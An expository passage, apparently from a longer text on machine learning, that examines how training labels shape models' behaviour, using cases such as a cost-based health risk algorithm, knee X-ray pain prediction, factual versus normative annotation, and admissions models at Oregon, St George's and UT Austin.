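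Cost was a proxy label for medical need, and an ordinary held-out test could not have exposed the difference between the two because its answers would also have been costs. The industry's comparison of the ten most widely used algorithms scored them on how well they predicted costs. Similarly, arrests are a proxy for crimes, and a university's ratings of applicants' personal qualities are a proxy for those qualities.

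### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and inputs but different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
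| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding expensive and ill patients, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first and the last.

The study's most prominent estimate is that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%, which is a larger increase. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly, and it never brought in sick White patients from below the cutoff. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is therefore a better guide to the effect of a new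 label.

The number of illnesses is a proxy too, because an illness counts only if a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the study had more illnesses on record but fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9), so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. The sickest patients also aren't necessarily the ones a nurse can help most. The ideal label would be the difference the programme makes to each patient, which a hospital could estimate only by comparing similar patients with and without it.

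Cost had some logic as a label, since the programmes are partly meant to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes don't reduce spending overall. The programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs would therefore have been a better label even for a health system whose only aim was to save money.

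Doctors had access to patients' records and took part in the enrolment decisions, but they corrected the algorithm only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking people at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%.

Morse identifies the maker as Optum in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", saying that health systems use much more than cost to select patients. That may be true in general, but the enrolment figures suggest that the other information made little difference at this hospital. The maker also repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers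 then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted costs, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In April 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission issued a general warning to companies that selling or using racially biased algorithms breaks the law on unfair and deceptive practices, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

### Why more data may not help

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when a model is trained on a poor label, giving it more information about each person can make its predictions worse.

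Their main example is a model that predicts arrests because nobody has a full record of crimes. Two people have each been arrested three times, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so this person has probably committed fewer offences than the other. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, this person is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. Adding the neighbourhood improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

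More generally, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that a developer should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike in the model's other inputs, it is related to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, extra information generally helps. Developers can rarely check which case applies because they lack data on the true outcome, which the researchers had to simulate for their own study of criminal risk. The model that uses neighbourhood would score better in a held-out test on arrests, even when it was worse at predicting crime.

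### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

A better label can also expose a weakness in a professional standard. The case study in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* is a 2021 project on knee arthritis by Pierson and colleagues, including Obermeyer and Mullainathan.

Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients. Radiologists grade the knee damage visible in an X-ray from 0 to 4, on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. These grades explain little of the difference in pain. On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on average than other patients, and still 9.7 points worse when compared with patients who had the same grade. Either the additional pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the knee had painful damage that the grades don't measure.

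Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on knee X-rays from 2,877 patients, using patients' reported pain as the main label, and tested it on 1,295 others. Among patients with the same predicted pain, the gap in reported pain between Black and other patients shrank to 6.1 points. The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the original gap, compared with 9% for the radiologists' grades. Reported pain is closer than those grades to the purpose of treating a knee. A network trained only to reproduce the grades would at best have learned the grading standard, including whatever it overlooks.

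But the network could have narrowed the gap without finding any damage. If X-rays revealed a patient's race or clinic, the network could learn that certain groups report more pain, and comparing patients with equal predictions would then automatically remove part of the gap. Such shortcuts are a serious concern with these images. Dartmouth Health describes a study that used the same X-ray collection to train models that "predicted" whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes varied so much between clinical centres that a model could use recognising the centre as a shortcut for predicting outcomes from X-rays.

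Pierson and colleagues found no evidence that their network depended on where patients had joined the study, and its predictions were also related to pain within racial groups. In their most informative check, they trained a network without any Black patients. This network could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, but it still narrowed the gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse sets narrowed it 4.9 times as much as the grades. The researchers credit the diversity of the training data, though some of the additional improvement could come from recognising race.

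It is unclear what the network detected in the knees. Pierson and colleagues show a heat map of the regions that influenced a prediction, but this is weak evidence, since *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the bean predictions came with spurious maps of the same kind. The network also explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. If surgeons used its predictions instead of the grades, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The study had no data on whether surgery would relieve these patients' pain, which would be a better test of the label.

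### Describing a dog and judging it

Cost and need are obviously different, but labels can also differ when they seem to record the same thing. Suppose a block of flats bans large dogs. A developer could ask people which dogs in a set of photographs are large, or which break the rule. Both questions should get the same answers, and the first seems more objective.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented rules. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. An item broke the rule if it had any of three features.

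| Rule | Features that break it | Average gap between the two kinds of label |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
| Dogs in flats | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | About 20 points |
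| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | About 10 points |

The researchers recruited people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One group answered yes or no to each of the three features without seeing the rule, and the researchers recorded a violation if a person said yes to any of them. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labelled each item. If 12 people's factual answers implied that a dog broke the rule, but only 8 people in the other group said that it did, the gap was 20 percentage points.

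Factual labelling produced more violations under all four rules. MIT News reports an average gap of 8% for the dress code, slightly below the paper's figure of about 10%. The paper also gives a net difference, in which items that people judged more harshly when they knew the rule partly offset the others. This net difference was under 8 points for clothes and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

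The averages include many easy items, such as a man in a suit. With 20 people per group, only a large gap could be statistically significant for a single item. The gap was significant for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals whose factual labels were contentious, meaning at least 20% of people disagreed with the rest, the share was 63%.

### Harsher models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained two sets of models that differed only in their training labels. They used standard networks for images and text, held out about 30% of the items for testing, and compared the models' predictions with the judgments of people who knew the rule. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate under all four rules and more often predicted violations where people saw none.

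The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For the online comments, training a small language model on direct judgments instead of factual labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved it by 2.1%. This comparison is less certain than those for the photographs because the results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

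This design favours the models trained on direct judgments, because the correct answers in the test were also direct judgments. It therefore shows how much a developer loses by using factual labels if the aim is to reproduce people's decisions, but not whether those decisions were right.

A model trained on court judgments or benefit decisions has direct judgments as its labels, so it avoids this problem. It is more likely when a developer has a written rule but few past decisions, and pays people to label facts instead. Balagopalan and colleagues found examples in systems for checking clothing on building sites, detecting toxic comments and supervising online exams. They suspect the practice is standard but concede that developers disclose too little to prove it.

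### Possible reasons for the leniency

Only one of the two groups knew what the labels were for. Skin exposure that seems high in an office may seem normal at a party. The researchers therefore repeated the factual questions with some context, such as telling people that the clothes were for an office or school. The answers still differed from direct judgments under all four rules. For meals and dogs, the context made no clear difference.

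This also counts against an explanation based on purpose. Nunes and colleagues found that people consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording, so someone might excuse a large dog that looks calm enough for a flat. But asking people to consider whether dogs would be out of place in a small indoor space did not make the factual labels match the judgments. Asking whether items complied with the rule, instead of whether they broke it, also made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the judgment.

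Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people worry more about condemning someone wrongly than about describing a dog wrongly. They did not test this idea, but simple arithmetic shows how it could work. A person who wants to minimise the expected harm should report a violation only if its probability is above

cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation).

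If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that a dog counts as large would then call it large but would not say that it breaks a ban on large dogs.

The way the researchers combined the factual answers may explain part of the gap as well. Suppose people wrongly say yes to any yes-or-no question 5% of the time. An item that complies with the rule then has three chances of a false yes in the factual group, and it counts as a violation

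1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

of the time. A direct question about the rule gives only one chance, or 5%. This nine-point difference is about as large as the gap for clothes and comments, and it requires no leniency at all. There is some evidence against this explanation, because people who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. But they gave those answers as reasons for a judgment, and someone who had just decided that a meal was acceptable had little reason to tick "fried food".

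### Whether leniency is a mistake

Under the rules, any one of the three features is enough for a violation. By that standard, people are inconsistent when they call a dog large but deny that it breaks a ban on large dogs, and the models trained on factual labels applied the rule more faithfully. But for systems meant to reproduce human judgment, Balagopalan and colleagues regard people's direct judgment of whether a rule was broken as arguably the correct label. They leave open whether people ought to settle the facts first and then apply the rule.

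Whether this leniency reflects a norm depends largely on whether the people who gave the benefit of the doubt would defend doing so. Criminal courts openly give it when they acquit a defendant who is probably guilty, and people don't generally consider that a factual error. An experiment could vary the penalty, so that the owner of a dog that breaks the rule gets a reminder in one version and an eviction notice in another. If people became more lenient as the penalty grew, they would be following something like a standard of proof, and a model trained on factual labels would be missing a real norm. If the penalty made no difference, careless answers or the method of combining them would be more likely explanations.

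The participants were also online workers applying rules they had just read, not professionals trained in a rule and responsible for the result. MIT News reported in 2023 that the researchers wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors or lawyers, but no replication of that kind seems to have appeared.

Related work suggests that the result could change. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people looked for moralising passages in texts. Student assistants with a few months' experience of the project found them in 23–24% of cases, and more experienced researchers in 38%. They were classifying passages rather than enforcing a rule, and the experienced researchers were experts only in the project's own definition. Still, the gap of about 14 points was larger than the difference factual labelling made for clothes and comments, though not for meals or dogs.

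The method of settling disagreements between annotators also affects the labels. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of language models against professional codes of ethics, asks people directly whether a clause has been violated. In a set of 660 judgments on benign cases, an adjudicator's final labels gave a violation rate of 13.6%, while a majority vote of the three annotators gave 18.9%. A model trained on the majority's labels would probably be harsher than one trained on the adjudicator's, even though the question and the material were the same.

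Professionals would also be harder to study in this way, because researchers can't hide the rule from them. An online worker can judge a dog's size without knowing about the ban, but an employment lawyer who reads that a worker was late with a claim knows the legal consequence. A doctor who records that a patient is "unfit for work" knows that the patient may lose or gain a benefit. Some entries that look factual in institutional records may therefore reflect the writer's leniency or severity.

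## University admissions models fitted to past decisions

Admissions committees also produce labels that reflect both a standard and the committee members' own habits. But universities can follow the students they admit, so researchers can check whether a committee's ratings, or a model of those ratings, predicted how those students did later.

### A psychology department's admissions ratings

In 1971 the psychologist Robyn Dawes published such a check on the psychology department at the University of Oregon. The sample was 111 graduate students whom the department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated each student from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents the results alongside those of similar studies.

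Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three measures in the original applications: the score on a standard entrance test, the average undergraduate grade, and the selectivity of the student's college. A linear model multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. The weights can come from the committee's past ratings, from students' later performance, or from neither. The table gives the correlation of each prediction with the later faculty ratings.

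| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The committee's own average rating | 0.19 |
| Linear model of the committee's ratings | 0.25 |
| Linear model fitted to later performance and tested on other students | 0.38 |
| Linear model with random weights (average) | 0.39 |
| Linear model with equal weights | 0.48 |

The model of the committee predicted better than the committee did, with a correlation of 0.25 compared with 0.19. This comparison is weak, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year and only 23 students had usable ratings. With 23 students, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be luck. The sample also leaves out everyone the committee rejected, which probably makes the committee's judgement look worse than it was.

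Other studies found the same pattern with more data. At the University of Illinois, 80 psychology students predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Models fitted to each psychology student's predictions averaged 0.50, and every model did better than the student it was fitted to.

### How a copy can beat the original

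As with the model of the bail judges' decisions, the usual explanation is that the admissions model averages out the inconsistency of the people it imitates. Each rating reflects the rater's policy, which is the weight that person generally gives to grades, test scores and so on. It also reflects whatever pushed that particular rating away from the policy, such as tiredness or the strength of the previous file.

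Fitting a model to many ratings recovers the policy, because deviations that have nothing to do with the facts in the file tend to cancel out. The model then applies the policy in the same way every time, and two applicants with identical files get identical scores. If the deviations are also unrelated to how students turn out, then

correlation of ratings with performance = correlation of policy with performance × correlation of ratings with policy.

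The last term, the correlation between a rater's ratings and the rater's own policy, is below 1 for any inconsistent rater, so the ratings must predict worse than the policy. The Oregon figures would fit a committee whose ratings correlated at 0.76 with its own policy, since 0.25 × 0.76 = 0.19.

The argument fails if the deviations contain real information. A committee member might forgive a bad year of grades after reading in a letter that the student was ill, and a model with three inputs would leave out that information. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies better than models of the officers did (74% correct against 72%), but the result reversed when another researcher rescaled the data.

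Models with random weights pose a more serious problem for the idea that such a model has captured the experts' wisdom. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 of them for each study, fixing only the direction of the weights, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. On average, these did about as well as the models of the judges in most of the studies, and much better at Oregon. Changing the weights changes the predictions surprisingly little. For example, if two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first twice and a score that counts the second twice still have a correlation of 0.8.

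A model that outperforms the people whose decisions it was fitted to may therefore have learned very little of their standard. Performance in these studies depended on choosing relevant facts and knowing whether a higher value of each was better or worse, and the experts or the researchers had settled both before anyone fitted a model. The weights the Oregon committee gave those facts seem to have made predictions less accurate.

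### The screening program at St George's

Unlike Dawes, who could compare the committee with an outside measure, St George's Hospital Medical School in London tested its admissions program only against the selectors it was meant to replace. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and himself a selector, studied how staff chose whom to interview and wrote a program to do the same, hoping to save time and remove inconsistencies. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial, that Franglen adjusted the program until by 1979 it agreed with the selection panel's gradings 90–95% of the time. By 1982 it did all the initial screening.

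Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out in 1986 how the admissions model worked. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how he passed an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and asked Evans to try one applicant twice. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a woman who was not white, with everything else the same, which meant rejection.

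Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race discrimination law. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* summarises the commission's findings. The program classified applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" by their names and places of birth. It could penalise an applicant 15 points for a non-European name, and it penalised women three points on average. Together these penalties come to 18 points, the same as the difference on Collier's screen, where a higher score was worse.

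The commission found the school guilty of discrimination in 1988. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. UK Parliament's *St George's Medical School* records a minister's answer that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three people it had rejected. The commission recommended that all staff involved in selection find out what any program they use contains, and that no one person be solely responsible for a stage of the process.

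### Why averaging keeps a bias

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias already in the system. Dawes's result has the same explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three selectors take 10, 15 and 20 points off for a non-European name, and that each selector's grades also vary by a few points from day to day. A program fitted to their grades drops the daily variation, which goes in both directions, but keeps a penalty of about 15 points because all three selectors take points off. The penalty is part of the selectors' policy, as harsher treatment of untidy defendants was part of the bail judges' policy.

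The program also made the penalty harder to escape. In the 1970s, an applicant might have been assessed by the most lenient selector on a day when that selector was more lenient than usual. By 1982 the program was the only selector, and its penalty didn't vary from day to day.

The agreement rate could hardly have revealed any of this. Removing both penalties would have given interviews to at most 60 more applicants in 2,000, or 3%. If 60 others had lost their interviews to make room, 6% of the decisions would have changed. The program's decisions already differed from the selectors' 5–10% of the time, so a version without the penalties might have matched the selectors' decisions nearly as often.

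Collier's two entries were a better test, because they differed only in sex and race. That test would have been harder to run on the human selectors, which may be why St George's was the school that got caught. Its record was better than that of most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

The evidence is mixed on whether the staff regarded the penalty as a norm. When Evans complained in 1984, a manager told him to keep the matter confidential so that Collier would not hear of it. People who thought the penalty was proper would have had less reason to hide it. But Collier says a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong.

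### GRADE at the University of Texas

A later system learned its weights statistically and did not use race or sex. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe a model that the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used to sort applications to its PhD programme. They trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labelled with the committee's decision to admit or reject. The inputs included grades, test scores, research area, the words of recommendation letters and the applicant's previous universities.

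In 2013 GRADE scored 588 new applicants. It predicted the committee's decision correctly for 87.1% of them, but rejecting everyone would have been right for 84.4%, or about 16 fewer people. Waters and Miikkulainen agree that accuracy is not very informative here and emphasize the results at the extremes instead. GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes, and about a tenth of the admitted ones with none. It was much worse in the middle, where the committee's standard matters most.

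The department's reviewers read 148 middling files in full, but for 27 likely admissions and 413 likely rejections they only had to check whether they agreed with GRADE's score. The estimated reviewing time fell from 549 hours to 145. The check was supposed to cover information GRADE lacked, such as publications, awards and the reputation of the letter writers.

The 87.1% is hard to interpret because the reviewers could see GRADE's scores before they decided, and for 362 files a reviewer only confirmed the score. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the committee following the model, and any later version trained on those decisions would have learned partly from the earlier model's scores. A trial the year before was a cleaner test because reviewers worked without seeing the scores, but the published accuracy is for 2013.

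Some of what GRADE learned looks like the committee's standard. High grades helped, and a strong verbal score helped only if the quantitative score was also high. Letters with words like "research" and "award" predicted admission, while "good" and "class" predicted rejection. But applicants in machine learning and robotics got lower scores, because the department had many good applicants in those fields and limited room for them. Reviewers used GRADE's score as a measure of an applicant's quality, but it was based on the estimated chance of admission, so a strong applicant in a crowded field could look like a weaker one.

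Waters and Miikkulainen also tried giving the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. It gave all three a weight of zero, and they conclude that the committee decided on academic merit. The zero weights don't establish this, because their method sets a weight to zero whenever a feature adds too little to what the other features already predict. One of those features was how often the committee had admitted people from the applicant's university. If a committee marked down applicants from one country, and nearly all of them had studied there, the admission rates for those universities would already reflect the penalty, and national origin would add little to the prediction. A better check would compare the scores of applicants with similar qualifications from different groups. Inside Higher Ed quotes Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias, who was surprised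 that nobody seemed to have done such an audit.

In December 2020 the department tweeted that it had phased out GRADE. It posted the tweet on the day GRADE's creators described the system to physicists at the University of Maryland, in a talk that drew criticism online. The creators said they had built it to replicate the committee, not to improve on it. In the tweet, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the department attributed the withdrawal to the potential to encode bias, but a university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that the system had become too hard to maintain.

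### Scoring personal qualities in essays

GRADE learned from one overall decision per applicant, which mixed academic standards, crowded fields and any prejudice. Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, asked people to judge one quality at a time. They used 309,594 US college applications from 2008–09, each with an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or job. Research assistants and 36 admissions officers read 3,131 of the essays, with names and other identifying details removed, and marked whether each showed any of seven qualities, including leadership, perseverance and "prosocial purpose" (wanting to help others). The researchers then trained the language model RoBERTa to reproduce the marks.

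The model's scores agreed with the human raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other. For admissions officers, the average correlations were 0.60 and 0.28. This is Dawes's effect again, and it is less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose each officer's rating reflects a shared standard plus personal error. If two officers' ratings correlate at 0.28, a model that had learned the shared standard perfectly would correlate at √0.28, or about 0.53, with either officer's ratings, and at about 0.66 with their average. Both officers' errors lower their correlation with each other, whereas the model would add no error of its own.

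There was much more to learn for some qualities than for others. The officers' agreement was 0.60 for prosocial purpose but only 0.15 for goal pursuit, so it is doubtful that they had any common standard for goal pursuit. The research assistants, who had trained on written criteria until they agreed, reached 0.57 on goal pursuit.

Lira and colleagues then checked whether the scores predicted graduation within six years. On the essays that people had read, the admissions officers' ratings had an AUROC of 0.587 and the model's scores 0.603. The difference could be chance, so unlike the Illinois study, this one doesn't clearly show a model predicting better than the people whose judgments it was fitted to. In the other 306,463 applications, the model's scores had an AUROC of 0.576. Adding test scores, activities and background raised the AUROC to 0.690, and the model's scores still helped slightly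 after the researchers accounted for these factors.

A version trained directly on graduation did better from the essays alone, at 0.626, but that doesn't make it the better admissions model. Graduation also depends on whether students can pay the fees, and earlier research had found that the topics of application essays reflect family income. A model trained to predict graduation may therefore learn signs of family income, which is the usual risk with a proxy label. The seven qualities are at least ones that colleges say they want in students.

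The scores differed little between demographic groups, with an average gap of about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for test scores. The largest exception was prosocial purpose, on which both the model and the human raters scored women higher. The model's agreement with human raters differed between groups in about a tenth of the comparisons, and roughly half of those differences favoured the disadvantaged group. The scores also predicted graduation equally well across groups. Both this system and the one at St George's copied human judgements, but this one had a much better result, most likely because its raters judged a narrow question from essays without names, so there was little consistent bias to copy.

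But fairness between groups doesn't show that the model learned what the qualities mean. Lira and colleagues report that it gave an extremely high score for prosocial purpose to the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter". It had apparently learned to associate donating and children's shelters with helping others, and no real application had required it to take into account what was donated. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and a current language model would be unlikely to make this mistake.

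### When the other applicants change

A model may also fail on new applicants even if the standard hasn't changed and the model learned from every relevant fact. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) traces this to the limited number of places. Whether a school admits someone depends on who else applies, but most models score each applicant alone.

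A school might have two places, one for the applicant with the best English score and one for the applicant with the best maths score among the rest. Ann has 90 in English and 60 in maths, and Ben has 60 and 80, so both get in. Ben loses his place if a brilliant mathematician applies, and Ann loses hers if a brilliant writer applies instead. The same rule produces both results, but no fixed ranking of Ann and Ben fits both.

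Dong and colleagues tested how well models predict admissions when the applicant pool changes, using real applicants to 199 New York City high school programmes. They simulated the schools' published rules to determine who would get in, trained models on the 2021 applicants, and gradually replaced those applicants with people from 2022. Where a school ranked everyone on one list, accuracy barely fell as long as the model filled the places from the top of its own ranking. Accuracy fell much more where a school filled its places from three or six lists, for example to balance students with low, medium and high grades. The models even got worse at predicting outcomes for students in their own training data, because the new competition had changed whether those students would get in.

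A drop in accuracy from one year to the next is therefore poor evidence that a model failed to learn the standard, because it may have learned the standard as it applied to last year's applicants. New York avoids this problem by simulating the rules directly when it tells families whether their chances are low, medium or high. A university can't do this if its rule exists only in the judgement of its admissions staff. A university that wants a varied class is in the same position as the schools with several lists.

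### Recent uses and language models

Dong and colleagues report that universities generally don't let models make the whole decision. One highly selective US college uses predictions to group applications and set the order in which staff read them. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims developed an approach of this kind to replace test scores, which many colleges no longer require. The 2025 review *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* describes a tool for selecting trainee doctors that found 20 candidates whom the human screeners had overlooked. This is a sensible use of a model of past decisions. When screeners pass over a candidate whom their own policy would have favoured, someone should look again, and can reject the model's suggestion if the policy itself is at fault.

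General-purpose language models apply a different standard. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) tested how several of them decide on college applicants from different social backgrounds. All of them strongly favoured applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college or who qualified for an application fee waiver, whereas real admissions decisions often disfavour these applicants. The models also slightly preferred applicants from richer areas and private schools.

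These models had not been fitted to any college's decisions, so their preference is more likely to come from what people write about fair admissions, or from the companies' later training. It is unclear whether the difference is an improvement, as with the language models that followed precedent more strictly than American judges did. Many colleges say they want to consider an applicant's circumstances, and a model that does so may be closer to the stated policy than the admissions office is. But considering circumstances means weighing them with everything else in the file, and a strong preference for anyone with a fee waiver could be as mechanical as a cut-off on test scores.

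Applicants now use language models too, which changes what an essay can reveal. Lira and colleagues warned that applicants would learn to write what the scoring model rewards, and that richer ones would probably do it better. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* examined 815 applicants to one medical school in the 2023–24 cycle and found no reliable relationship between how human an essay looked to a detection program and whether the applicant got an interview or a place. The estimate for interviews was imprecise, ranging from slightly lower odds for human-looking essays to three times the odds. A model trained on essays from 2008 has a harder task than the school's human selectors, because it learned which words went with leadership when applicants wrote without language models.
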